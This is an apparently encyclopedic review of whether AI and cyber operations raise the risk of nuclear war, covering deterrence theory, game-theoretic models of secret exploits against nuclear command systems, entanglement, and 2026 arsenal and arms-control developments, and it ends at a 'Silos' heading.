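# Artificial intelligence, cyber weapons and the risk of nuclear war in the third nuclear age

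## Nuclear deterrence and the claim of a third nuclear age

Some scholars of international security call the present period of nuclear politics the "third nuclear age". In their view, the danger of nuclear war after 1945 depended mainly on how many nuclear weapons each state had, how accurately those weapons could strike and how well they would survive an attack. They think a period is now beginning in which other technologies matter about as much. Conventional missiles, missile defences, cyber tools and artificial intelligence (AI) may allow one state to find, disable or blunt another's nuclear weapons without firing any of its own, and several states are now acquiring such tools. Whether AI and cyber tools have actually made nuclear war more likely is a narrower and harder question, and nearly every argument about it concerns some part of nuclear deterrence.

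### How deterrence by retaliation works

A state deters an attack by persuading its opponent that the attack would not be worthwhile. It can do this by denial, convincing the opponent that the attack would fail, or by punishment, convincing it that even a successful attack would bring intolerable damage in return. Nuclear strategy has rested mostly on punishment. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could stop a large missile attack, so each relied on the threat of retaliation.

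That threat deters only if the victim can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. When both rivals have it, neither gains by shooting first, a condition known as mutual vulnerability or mutually assured destruction. States protect their retaliatory forces by putting missiles in hardened underground silos, moving them on trucks or sending them to sea. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States turned to submarines early, arguing that these were relatively safe from surprise attack.

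Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces or their control systems, as opposed to its cities. It can reward whoever strikes first, though it may sound more humane than attacking cities. Kristensen and Korda point out that one missile carrying ten warheads, each with its own target, can threaten up to ten silos, and if the missiles in those silos carry several warheads apiece, the attacker could destroy dozens of warheads with one missile. A government that expects such an attack has a reason to launch before it arrives. Russia and the United States have for decades given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert.

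Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. It can fail even when nobody wants a war. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist who did most to develop the idea, worried about a spiral of expectations in which each side is slightly tempted to strike first, knows the other is too, and so has a further reason to strike before the other does. Strategic stability is a related, broader term. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines it as a condition in which rivals deter each other and lack any rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict.

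Nuclear deterrence depends on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. Even a well-hidden submarine contributes nothing to retaliation if it never receives its orders. NC3 is therefore a target itself, and an attacker might reach it through a computer network as well as with a bomb.

Nuclear weapons could be used deliberately, inadvertently or accidentally. Deliberate use is a strategic choice by a government, for example to stave off defeat in a conventional war. Inadvertent use grows unintentionally out of conventional fighting, as when one side bombs a base without realising that it also houses nuclear missiles (an example of what specialists call entanglement). Accidental use results from error, without a decision to use the weapons. A launch ordered because of a false alarm is hard to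 classify, because the leader does decide to use the weapons, but in response to an attack that is not happening.

### From two nuclear ages to a third

A few articles had used the phrase "third nuclear age" from 2018 onward. Futter and Zala (2021), in *Strategic non-nuclear weapons and the onset of a Third Nuclear Age*, developed it into a broad argument about the sources of nuclear danger. They start from the conventional division of nuclear history into two periods. The first age ran from 1945 to the end of the Cold War. The main fear was a war between the two superpowers, and governments tried to contain the danger with secure second-strike forces and, later, arms control treaties. The second age began around 1989 to 1991, as attention shifted, above all in Washington, to regional powers, "rogue states" and terrorists.

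In Futter and Zala's account, the shift from the second nuclear age to the third began with American strategists of the 1990s. These strategists doubted that a state like North Korea would respond to the threat of punishment as Moscow had, and they did not want a handful of missiles to limit American freedom of action. They therefore favoured denial, and argued for leaving the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and building missile defences and conventional weapons precise enough to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. Advocates maintained that these systems were for use only against rogue states, but in sufficient numbers they could threaten other states' missiles too. Futter and Zala argue that Russia and China reacted by embracing similar weapons. Great-power rivalry then returned, with these weapons still in place. Futter and Zala summarise the result, in terms they call somewhat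 simplistic, as "First Nuclear Age politics with Second Nuclear Age technology".

They call the weapons in question strategic non-nuclear weapons, and sort the underlying technology into four groups:

- missile defences that destroy incoming warheads by hitting them;
- conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces or what supports them, including cruise missiles, hypersonic gliders, new means of hunting submarines, and anti-satellite weapons;
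- cyber operations against nuclear systems;
- a digital environment of better sensors, faster processing and, increasingly, AI, which helps forces to find and follow targets.

Futter and Zala distinguish cyber attacks that cause a nuclear launch from those that undermine a state's ability to launch, a distinction that popular accounts often miss. They are more concerned with the second kind, in which an attacker prevents a launch, blinds or floods a warning system, or merely leaves the owner unsure whether the weapons will work when needed. In 2021 they described AI as still in its infancy and saw its main use in tracking and locating enemy forces, which is now the most dated part of the article.

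The four groups matter most in combination. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and a rival has interceptors that could stop ten. On their own, the interceptors make almost no difference. But if the rival can first use good sensors, conventional missiles and cyber attacks to disable 95 per cent of the force, ten warheads remain, and the interceptors might stop all of them. This is why Futter and Zala object to judging each technology separately.

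Futter and Zala concede that a disarming strike with non-nuclear weapons alone is not technically feasible and may never become so during the third nuclear age. Their argument rests on how states perceive the threat. Nuclear forces take many years to build and then stay in service for decades, so planners have to design them against what a rival might one day have. Futter and Zala quote Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary of the 1960s, who recalled having to decide, on incomplete and often contradictory information, which forces to start building against Soviet forces that might exist in the future. A further worry is that, if there is a taboo around nuclear weapons, a non-nuclear first strike may seem easier to order, and the target state may expect it to be easier.

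This argument is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to refute. If fear is enough, a technical study showing that submarines remain safe does not disprove it. The best reply is that fears have observable effects on budgets, deployments and doctrine. There is some evidence of this kind. Kristensen and Korda, who have no stake in the idea of a third age, list several reasons why states modernise their arsenals, including ageing equipment, corporate lobbying and the lack of treaties. They say that perhaps the most important is the wish to keep a secure second strike against opponents' improving offensive and defensive capabilities. However, some of those improvements are nuclear, so their judgement does not isolate the effect of the non-nuclear tools.

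### Four possible futures

Futter and Zala consider several possible outcomes. In the one they think most likely, the spread of strategic non-nuclear weapons drives arms racing, but no state gains a lasting lead. Second-strike forces survive but become larger and more expensive, and the risks of misperception and escalation rise. The world would look something like the 1950s and 1960s, with more countries involved. One possible benefit is that a country considering building its first few bombs might decide against it, knowing how easily others could destroy them.

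A second possibility is that one state, most plausibly the United States, gains a temporary advantage that casts doubt on its opponents' ability to retaliate. Futter and Zala regard this as highly destabilising. The weaker side would feel pressure to use its weapons before losing them, to keep them on high alert and to rush unproven countermeasures into service, which would make accidents more likely. The stronger side might take more risks, partly because it believes its own intentions are defensive and assumes others can see this.

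Futter and Zala prefer a scenario of restraint, through arms control, risk reduction and shared norms. This would require leading states to forgo advantages they could have, and Futter and Zala doubt that any such restraint would be permanent. They expect arms control to follow a period of arms racing, as it did in the Cold War.

In the last scenario, strategic non-nuclear weapons displace nuclear ones. Nuclear forces become so vulnerable that states rely on conventional and cyber weapons for deterrence, and technology rather than diplomacy might even bring about disarmament. The authors rate this the least likely outcome. It would not necessarily be peaceful, since conventional war could become more common and Schelling's spiral can start between any two forces that might disarm each other.

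The claim that the world has entered a third nuclear age does not by itself mean that nuclear war has become more probable, though it is often read that way. Futter and Zala think the risks are rising on current trends, but two of their four scenarios could leave the world no more dangerous than before, and they insist that political choices will decide which of the four comes about.

### Objections to the idea of nuclear ages

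Futter (2022), a proponent of the division into nuclear ages, acknowledges in a later paper, *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age*, that scholars disagree about how many ages there have been and when each began. One analyst was writing about a fourth age as early as 2009. Futter can date the start of the third only to a gradual transition over about a decade. He also grants that the scheme makes more sense from a Western viewpoint and may have a "post-colonial" underpinning, because it leaves out most of the experience of countries beyond Europe and North America. For example, the regional nuclear rivalry between India and Pakistan did not end when the United States turned its attention back to Russia and China.

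The contrast between a stable first nuclear age and an unstable third assumes that the superpowers accepted mutual vulnerability, and it is not clear that they did. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports the historian Francis Gavin's view that the United States never truly accepted that an adversary's nuclear weapons should deter it, and that its war plans reflected a wish to make nuclear war winnable. If he is right, today's interest in counterforce is less of a break from the past than the term "third nuclear age" suggests.

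Futter, Castelli and colleagues (2025) try to answer the charge of narrowness in *The Global Third Nuclear Age*, which draws on dozens of interviews and on sources in languages other than English to examine the politics of 20 countries. They expect the third nuclear age to bring friction among four groups, which they call "Nuclear Traditionalists", "Technological Transformers", "Hedgers and Balancers" and "Activists and Protestors". They also argue that the routes to nuclear security will differ considerably from one country to another. This variation makes the thesis more credible as a description of world politics but also less simple, since the same technology may frighten one government and reassure its neighbour.

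Whether AI and cyber tools have raised the risk of war depends little on how nuclear history is divided into ages. Someone who rejects this division can still ask whether a particular tool weakens a particular state's second-strike capability. The third nuclear age thesis contributes a set of mechanisms to look for.

### Nine arsenals and very little arms control

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 on missiles or at bases with operational forces. About 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count since updated for 2026, breaks the totals down by country.

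| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | few, if any | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

These are outside estimates, and they are rough for the more secretive states. The world total has fallen far from its 1986 peak of about 70,300 warheads, and it is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

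China's build-up attracts the most attention. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads during 2025. It now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the US Defense Department believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China is also developing an early-warning system, which would allow it to launch under attack. Its stockpile is still much smaller than Russia's or the United States', and Kristensen and Korda expect it to remain so. Writers on the subject who have begun to call the three countries nuclear "peers" are therefore exaggerating as far as warheads are concerned.

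New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for data exchanges, notifications and inspections (Mishra, 2026, *UN chief warns of 'grave moment'*). President Trump rejected President Putin's offer to keep observing the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial sharply critical of Trump. Losing the information may matter as much as losing the warhead limit, because each side now has to guess more about what the other is doing.

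In May 2026 the five-yearly conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, also failed. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records that after four weeks the delegates could not agree on a final document, the third failure in a row. The immediate obstacle was apparently that the United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme.

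One hopeful development came on 19 November 2026, when the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and declared that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear war and proliferation and no mention of AI or cyber operations. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that the meeting could become a starting point but that there was no basis for saying formal talks would begin soon. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported his remarks in *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

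### What AI could do, and how it could matter

"AI" in this setting covers several different uses. In sensing and targeting, software sorts satellite images, radar returns or underwater sound to locate mobile missiles and submarines. In warning, it helps to judge whether an attack is under way. In decision support, it summarises intelligence, estimates an opponent's intentions or suggests what to do. A language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions, analyse situations and recommend actions, could serve this purpose. In cyber operations, AI can help an attacker build an exploit, a working means of entering and disrupting an opponent's computer system, or help a defender find and fix the same vulnerability first. In automated launch, a machine would fire nuclear weapons without a human decision.

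Public debate tends to start with automated launch. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observed in November 2026 that governments have found this relatively easy to disavow, although they have not formally committed to renouncing it. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many NC3 systems, and that analysts assume it is used mainly in support work such as maintenance and training. States define a "human in the loop" differently, but the term means that a person must take or approve a decision. A promise to keep a human in the loop would cover automated launch, but not a rival's use of AI to find a country's submarines. That use could harm the country even if its own nuclear forces had no AI.

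These uses could raise the risk of war in three ways. One is misperception. Leaders could misread an event or an intention, perhaps because a warning system is wrong or because they mistake a cyber intrusion aimed at conventional forces for preparation for a nuclear strike. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make such errors harder to catch.

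Another channel is pressure on retaliatory forces. A state that loses confidence in its second strike will probably try to restore it. It could build more warheads, prepare to launch on warning, or authorize lower commanders in advance to launch nuclear weapons (predelegation). *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists responses like these and warns that they could reduce stability further. This channel operates over years of peacetime, and much of its effect may come from states trying to make themselves safer.

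The remaining channel is instability in a crisis, when leaders have incentives to strike first and little time to decide. Faster weapons and larger flows of data leave them less time for each judgement, and people under time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. The channels also reinforce one another, since a force on hair-trigger alert makes any misreading more dangerous.

Each of these mechanisms can also work in the opposite direction and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The same introduction notes that spying on an opponent's networks may correct a false belief about its intentions, that AI may help analysts identify real signals, that satellites can give leaders more time, and that good cyber defence helps orders get through. It is pessimistic about the short to medium term, but this is a judgement about how the opposing effects balance, which one cannot settle by listing mechanisms.

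### Why the evidence is indirect

Counting past cases cannot show whether the risk of nuclear war has risen, because no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war. The only nuclear attacks in war took place in August 1945, when one state had the bomb. The absence of nuclear war since then is limited evidence about the risk. If, purely for illustration, the yearly chance of nuclear war were constant at just under 4 per cent, there would still be about one chance in 20 of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet test without a war.

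Detecting a change in the risk is harder still. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent, a decade would pass without one about 90 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of ten). If new technology doubled the yearly chance to 2 per cent, the figure would be about 82 per cent. Because these figures are so close, ten years without nuclear war would be only weak evidence about whether the risk had doubled, even though a doubling would be very serious.

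Even if the danger clearly rose, it would be hard to identify the cause, because militaries took up AI and cyber tools in the same years as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, China's nuclear build-up and the end of New START. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, since governments reveal little about NC3 and have good reason to hide a cyber exploit that works.

Researchers therefore study the risk of nuclear war indirectly. They use theory to work out who would gain by striking first, calculate whether sensors could find a missile force, review records of past false alarms, examine recent wars between nuclear-armed rivals, observe people and language models in simulated crises, and ask forecasters for numerical estimates. Each method requires a further inference to estimate the probability of an actual war. For example, an officer who declines to launch in a wargame knows that the crisis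 is not real, and the game cannot measure how far that behaviour would carry over to a real one.

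## What deterrence theory predicts about cyber weapons and first strikes

Strategists studied who would gain by striking first long before computer networks mattered to nuclear forces, and most arguments about cyber weapons build on that work. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could still frighten each other into war. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

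### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling's example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Nuclear-armed states can increase each other's fear in the same way if a surprise attack brings some advantage and each sees some chance that the other will attack, whether by choice, irrationally or by mistake.

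In the simplest form of Schelling's model, the fear of surprise adds nothing to the danger below a certain limit, rather than increasing it a little with each round of mutual suspicion. Let peace be worth 1 to each state, a successful surprise attack *h*, suffering such an attack −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each state also has a known probability, *P*, of attacking when it should not. Holding back remains the better choice for both as long as each *P* is less than 1 − *h*. If either *P* exceeds that limit, both states attack at once.

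When *h* is 0.5, each state can tolerate a chance of up to 50 per cent that the other will attack irrationally. If a cyber weapon made surprise more rewarding and raised *h* to 0.8, for example, the tolerable chance would fall to 20 per cent. If the model is right, cyber weapons could have no effect on stability over a wide range and a very large effect just beyond it.

This result requires both states to know the probabilities and to calculate calmly. In two other versions of the model, each side's fear does increase the other's. In one, people shoot out of nervousness, and each person becomes more nervous on seeing that the other is nervous. In the other, both states are rational but rely on imperfect warning systems, which can miss an attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. For a given quality of equipment, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that fears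 attack demands less evidence before it responds, so it becomes more likely to launch on a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to demand less evidence too. Both end up with more sensitive systems than they would choose if they could make an enforceable agreement.

Schelling concluded that a state can gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. By the same logic, an intruder who corrupts a rival's warning data also endangers their own country, because the rival may then launch in error.

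### Weapons that work only while hidden

A threat of retaliation deters only if the other side knows about it, which is the starting point of *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016). A nuclear-armed state can parade its missiles and let satellites photograph its bases without weakening its threat much, because an enemy that knows about the missiles still cannot stop them all. But any evidence detailed enough to convince a victim that a cyber exploit is real will also show the victim what to repair. A state can therefore use an exploit but can hardly threaten anyone with it, which Gartzke and Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem.

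They combine it with a common theory of war, that rivals fight when they disagree about how a fight would turn out. If both know the likely result, they can usually find a settlement that each prefers to fighting, and nuclear weapons make the result unusually obvious. But if one state has secretly broken into the other's NC3 and can block a launch, it believes that it does not need to back down. The victim, unaware that its deterrent has failed, pushes harder than it otherwise would. The intruder could correct this misjudgement only by giving up its advantage.

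Earlier writers had mostly worried about a victim that discovers an intrusion and feels it must use its weapons or lose them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen but consider an undiscovered intrusion more dangerous, because a victim that learns of its weakness may decide to compromise. If the victim finds the intrusion but cannot repair the damage in time, the intruder may briefly be able to extract concessions. If the victim does repair it, the two sides again agree about the balance of power, but the victim now knows that its rival was preparing to disarm it, which may worsen the crisis.

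On this account, the most dangerous pairing is a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state has the skill to break into the weak state's nuclear systems, and the weak state's small arsenal makes disabling it attractive. Two strong states should be safer, since each has redundant systems and competent defenders. Gartzke and Lindsay, who are otherwise sceptical about cyberwar, say that cyber weapons slightly increase the overall risk of nuclear war, which is still tiny.

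Their contrast between visible nuclear weapons and hidden cyber weapons is too simple, as they partly concede. States hide the positions of submarines and mobile missiles, which they often rely on for a second strike. Some exploits would also still work after the attacker revealed them, such as an implant in hardware that the victim cannot reach during the crisis. These exceptions do not refute the argument, which requires only that the two sides hold different beliefs about whether the victim's weapons will work.

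### A game of chicken with a secret exploit

Soper (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, turned these ideas into a formal game at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He began with the game of chicken, in which two states in a crisis must each stand firm or submit. If only one stands firm, it wins and the other loses. If both submit, they compromise, and if both stand firm, the result is nuclear war. Soper assumes only that each state prefers winning to compromise, compromise to losing, and losing to nuclear war. For illustration, these outcomes could be worth 1, 0, −1 and −10.

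The game has two equilibria in which one side reliably submits. In a third, each side stands firm with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between standing firm and submitting. That probability is the gain from winning instead of compromising (1) divided by the sum of that gain and the extra loss from disaster compared with submission (9), which is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. Against such an opponent, standing firm is worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 on average, and submitting is worth 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1. Both sides stand firm in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of crises.

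Soper then gives each side a "left of launch" capability, a means of disabling the other's weapons before they leave the ground. Both sides know how likely each capability is to work. In this version the chance of a full nuclear exchange never rises:

- If neither capability reaches a threshold (90 per cent reliability, with the payoffs above), the states stand firm more often but their launches also fail more often, and the two effects cancel exactly.
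- If one state's capability exceeds the threshold, the other state submits.
- If both exceed it, both states always stand firm, but so many launches fail that a full exchange is rarer than before.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Soper counts only the cases in which both sides' weapons get through. If each side's cyber capability works 95 per cent of the time, that happens in only 0.25 per cent of crises, but at least one side's weapons get through in almost 10 per cent. The game also treats the victim of a one-sided nuclear attack as no worse off than a state that backs down, though Soper changes that assumption in a later variant.

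The danger that Gartzke and Lindsay describe comes from secrecy. The following example extends Soper's game with a hidden exploit and invented numbers, and is not one of his results. State A secretly holds an exploit that will block State B's launch with probability *q*. B suspects nothing and stands firm 10 per cent of the time, as before. A was previously indifferent between its two options, so even a small chance that the exploit will work makes A stand firm every time. Disaster now happens whenever B stands firm and the exploit fails, which has a probability of 0.1 × (1 − *q*).

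| Reliability of A's secret exploit (*q*) | Chance of disaster in a crisis |
|---|---|
| No exploit | 1% |
| 0.25 | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% |

In this example, a mediocre exploit is more dangerous than an excellent one because it emboldens A without protecting it. The exploit raises the risk unless *q* exceeds 0.9. A's initial indifference exaggerates the effect, since even an exploit that will almost certainly fail changes A's behaviour completely. Few real leaders would stake their country on a 5 per cent chance. The percentages also depend on the payoffs. If disaster counted as −1,000 instead of −10, the risk with a half-reliable secret exploit would be only 0.05 per cent, but still 500 times the risk without it.

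If A reveals the exploit, B might yield, ending the crisis without a war, or repair the hole, returning both sides to the original game. Suppose that B yields whenever it cannot make the repair in time, and let *r* be the chance that it can. With the original payoffs, A gains by revealing the exploit only if *r* is less than 1 − *q*, so A has more reason to hide a more reliable exploit. If the exploit is 50 per cent reliable, B's chance of making the repair must be below 50 per cent for A to gain. If it is 90 per cent reliable, B's chance must be below 10 per cent.

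Much depends on B suspecting nothing. Soper also considers states that each know the other might have a strong capability. If each thinks this is likely enough, a state that lacks such a capability submits in the only equilibrium without randomising. A rival that suspects a hidden exploit may therefore behave much more cautiously than one that has never considered the possibility.

### Entanglement

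War could also start through confusion. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, distinguishes this risk from that of leaders escalating for rational reasons. He describes the standard for NC3 as "always-never", meaning that the weapons must always be ready when a legitimate leader gives the order, and that nobody must ever be able to fire them by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one of these requirements tend to make the other harder to meet.

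Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten command, warning and communication systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, a state may attack such a system to win the battle at hand and also damage its enemy's nuclear command. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks". He thinks they are becoming more likely because weapons have improved and because China, Russia and the United States all envisage striking the other side's command systems in their war plans. He also thinks they are becoming more serious because the United States relies more on shared systems, as the others probably do, and because it cut many backups after the Cold War to save money.

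New weapons can create entanglement. Acton gives the example of American long-range hypersonic gliders with conventional warheads. Russia's best means of detecting them would be the satellites that watch for nuclear launches, so the United States would gain a purely conventional reason to attack those satellites.

A state that fears a cyberattack on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) threatens its whole arsenal might use nuclear weapons while it still can. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, judges that such a state would more likely launch a limited strike to terrify its opponent into stopping than try to disarm it. Even a state confident that it could still retaliate might misread the attack. If the United States wrongly concluded during a war that Russia was hacking its early-warning system, it might infer that Russia was trying to weaken American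 missile defences before a nuclear attack. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on NC3.

Acton identifies three ways in which cyber operations add to the confusion:

- The victim may mistake espionage for an attack. Spies and saboteurs can enter a network through the same hole, and working out what a piece of malware does may take longer than a crisis allows.
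- Malware may spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one.
- The victim may blame its opponent for an intrusion by someone else.

A well-made cyberattack might also leave no trace, so finding nothing does little to reassure a worried government. It may blame hackers when an old component fails. In peacetime, this worry may lead it to predelegate launch authority, or to remove the electronic locks on its weapons in case an enemy uses them to block a launch. Either step makes unauthorised use more likely.

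Acton worries about a victim that is too afraid for its forces, while Gartzke and Lindsay worry about one that is too confident in them. A government can hardly be both about the same system at the same time, so the total risk is not simply the sum of the two dangers. They also call for different remedies. Telling a rival that its NC3 is vulnerable would correct its overconfidence but might cause the panic that Acton fears.

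The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* disputes that entanglement is dangerous on balance. It points out that the United States and other countries have struck systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. It also suggests that there may be "deterrence through entanglement", in which leaders leave shared systems alone because attacking them is too risky. This is plausible, but it works only if the attacker knows that the system is shared and considers the risk. Acton's simplest remedy is to teach defence establishments about shared systems and their risks, so he evidently doubts that they already take these into account.

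### How the shape of a network might matter

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, thinks that both sides of this dispute have neglected how nuclear networks are built. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors, data centres and command posts, and the pathways between them. A network with many small nodes and many alternative pathways can lose a large number of nodes and still function, whereas one that sends everything through a few large hubs may fail entirely if it loses one of them. States still have good reasons to prefer hubs for nuclear weapons, because hubs are efficient and make tight control easier.

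Schneider combines this distinction with entanglement to produce four predictions.

| | A few large hubs, few pathways | Many small nodes, many pathways |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled with conventional forces** | Inadvertent nuclear use most likely | Accidental nuclear use most likely |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Deliberate nuclear use most likely | Most resistant to cyberattack, but also the costliest and least efficient |

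A deliberate first strike is more tempting when nuclear forces have their own hubs, because the attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect a large and lasting effect. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, they become attractive targets in a conventional war, and losing them may push the victim towards using nuclear weapons. If the shared nodes are small and numerous, no single attack achieves much, but the network becomes so complicated that its operators may not understand what is going wrong.

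Real nuclear forces fall into more than one cell. Early warning once depended on a few satellites. Schneider argues that in digitally advanced states such as the United States it now draws on many sensors, so losing one matters much less, and AI can help to fill the gap. But the data from these sensors flow into a few processing centres, which are more valuable targets than any single sensor. Nuclear delivery systems have become scarcer since the Cold War, and many also have conventional roles. Governments deliberately keep the number of command posts small so that nobody else can order a launch.

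Schneider argues that attacks on trust in data are the most dangerous. An intruder who cannot destroy a network may still be able to feed it false information. As algorithms become more complex, operators understand less about how the algorithms reach their results, so even a small manipulation might lead people to distrust all of the system's output. Elsewhere she calls command nodes the most dangerous vulnerabilities, but also the hardest to hack. She seems to mean that a successful attack on command would have the worst effects, but that corrupted data are more likely to lead to nuclear use.

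The weak point is the step from distrust to launch, because officers who no longer believe their screens could equally refuse to act. Schneider reports that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when cyber vulnerabilities might have caused them. She also classes such a launch as accidental use, although an officer who launches on false data has decided to launch. Her table is best read as a set of hypotheses, which are hard to test because of secrecy.

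### The theoretical case for restraint

Uncertainty about cyber weapons may also make leaders more careful. An attacker cannot usually test an exploit on the real target without risking discovery, so it cannot be sure that the exploit will work. Anyone planning a disarming strike would want to be nearly certain. With the illustrative payoffs used above, a surprise attack is better than a compromise worth 0 only if the exploit is more than about 91 per cent reliable. If disaster counts as −1,000, the threshold rises to 99.9 per cent. In the game of chicken, by contrast, any advantage was enough to make A stand firm, because A was counting on B to back down. An exploit that is far too unreliable to justify a deliberate first strike might therefore still embolden a leader in a crisis.

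Acton considers a cyber "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear command fanciful, because nuclear-armed states probably have several overlapping systems and, given time, could find ways to send orders without electronics. He thinks an attacker could hope for a "pause button" at best. That could still help an attacker with enough conventional or nuclear weapons to exploit the delay, which is why Futter and Zala insist on judging such tools in combination.

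In a footnote to the burglar example, Schelling observes that if both men know the burglar's ammunition may be wet, each becomes less likely to shoot. Doubts about whether weapons will work can calm a confrontation in the same way. But if A suspects that B's nuclear missiles may fail, A has less reason to fear retaliation as well as less reason to fear a surprise attack.

Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, gives a broader account of restraint, arguing that cyber operations with strategic effects are difficult to plan, unreliable and rarely very damaging to the victim. Because such operations are secret and deniable, the targeted government can take its time and need not respond in public. Intruders also risk losing a valuable source of intelligence if they attack. But Lonergan makes an exception for a narrow set of conditions involving conventional and nuclear forces that depend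 on each other. This is close to Acton's concern, so the two positions conflict less than they first appear to.

Schneider attributes much of the disagreement to the evidence each camp uses. The pessimists reason from theories of nuclear stability, while the optimists reason from past cyber incidents, which have seldom led to violence. But hardly any of those incidents threatened a state's ability to retaliate. Neither camp can show by argument alone that its conclusions apply to an attack on NC3.

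### Premises that only evidence can settle

Gartzke and Lindsay's argument assumes that an exploit can stay hidden in a well-defended network and still work when a crisis comes, and that leaders will take greater risks because they have one. Technical studies and wargames can provide some evidence about these premises.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examined how China and the United States might respond to discovering hacking that lays the groundwork for a later attack. Such hacking is hard to tell apart from espionage. Some scholars expect a state that finds such an intruder to use force, while others see little sign that cyber capabilities affect conflicts between states at all. Based on leaders' views and military practice in both countries, the study concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis "cannot be dismissed", but it left the size of that risk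 open.

Acton's argument and Schneider's both depend on how much nuclear and conventional forces actually share, and on whether people who receive a doubtful warning launch or wait. Acton's also depends on how vulnerable governments believe they are, and even specialists within one country disagree about that. He quotes three Russian experts, including a former general in the missile forces, who thought Russia's nuclear command was probably not vulnerable to cyberattack because it was isolated and well protected. At about the same time, another influential Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats because they might paralyse the whole command system.

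## Technical studies of whether nuclear forces can be found and destroyed

Whether a government is right to fear a disarming strike depends partly on engineering. Concrete and steel protect missiles in silos, whose positions are known, while missiles on trucks or submarines survive by being hard to find. Researchers outside government can use published data on accuracy, sensors and geography to estimate how well each kind of protection works, but their estimates are rough because the most important figures are secret.

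Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that this protection is failing, a case they began making in 2006. In a policy brief on the article, International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they argue that missiles have become accurate enough to destroy hardened targets, that remote sensing is making forces harder to hide, and that arsenal cuts since the Cold War have left fewer targets. The brief mentions AI only as one of several advances that compound these trends. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

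In a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society, critics objected that Lieber and Press had not compared improvements in finding nuclear forces with the countermeasures available to those hiding them. The critics agreed that many technologies were improving but did not accept that this would give the advantage to the side searching. Other studies make that comparison for particular forces, and their results differ sharply between silos, trucks and submarines.

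### Silos

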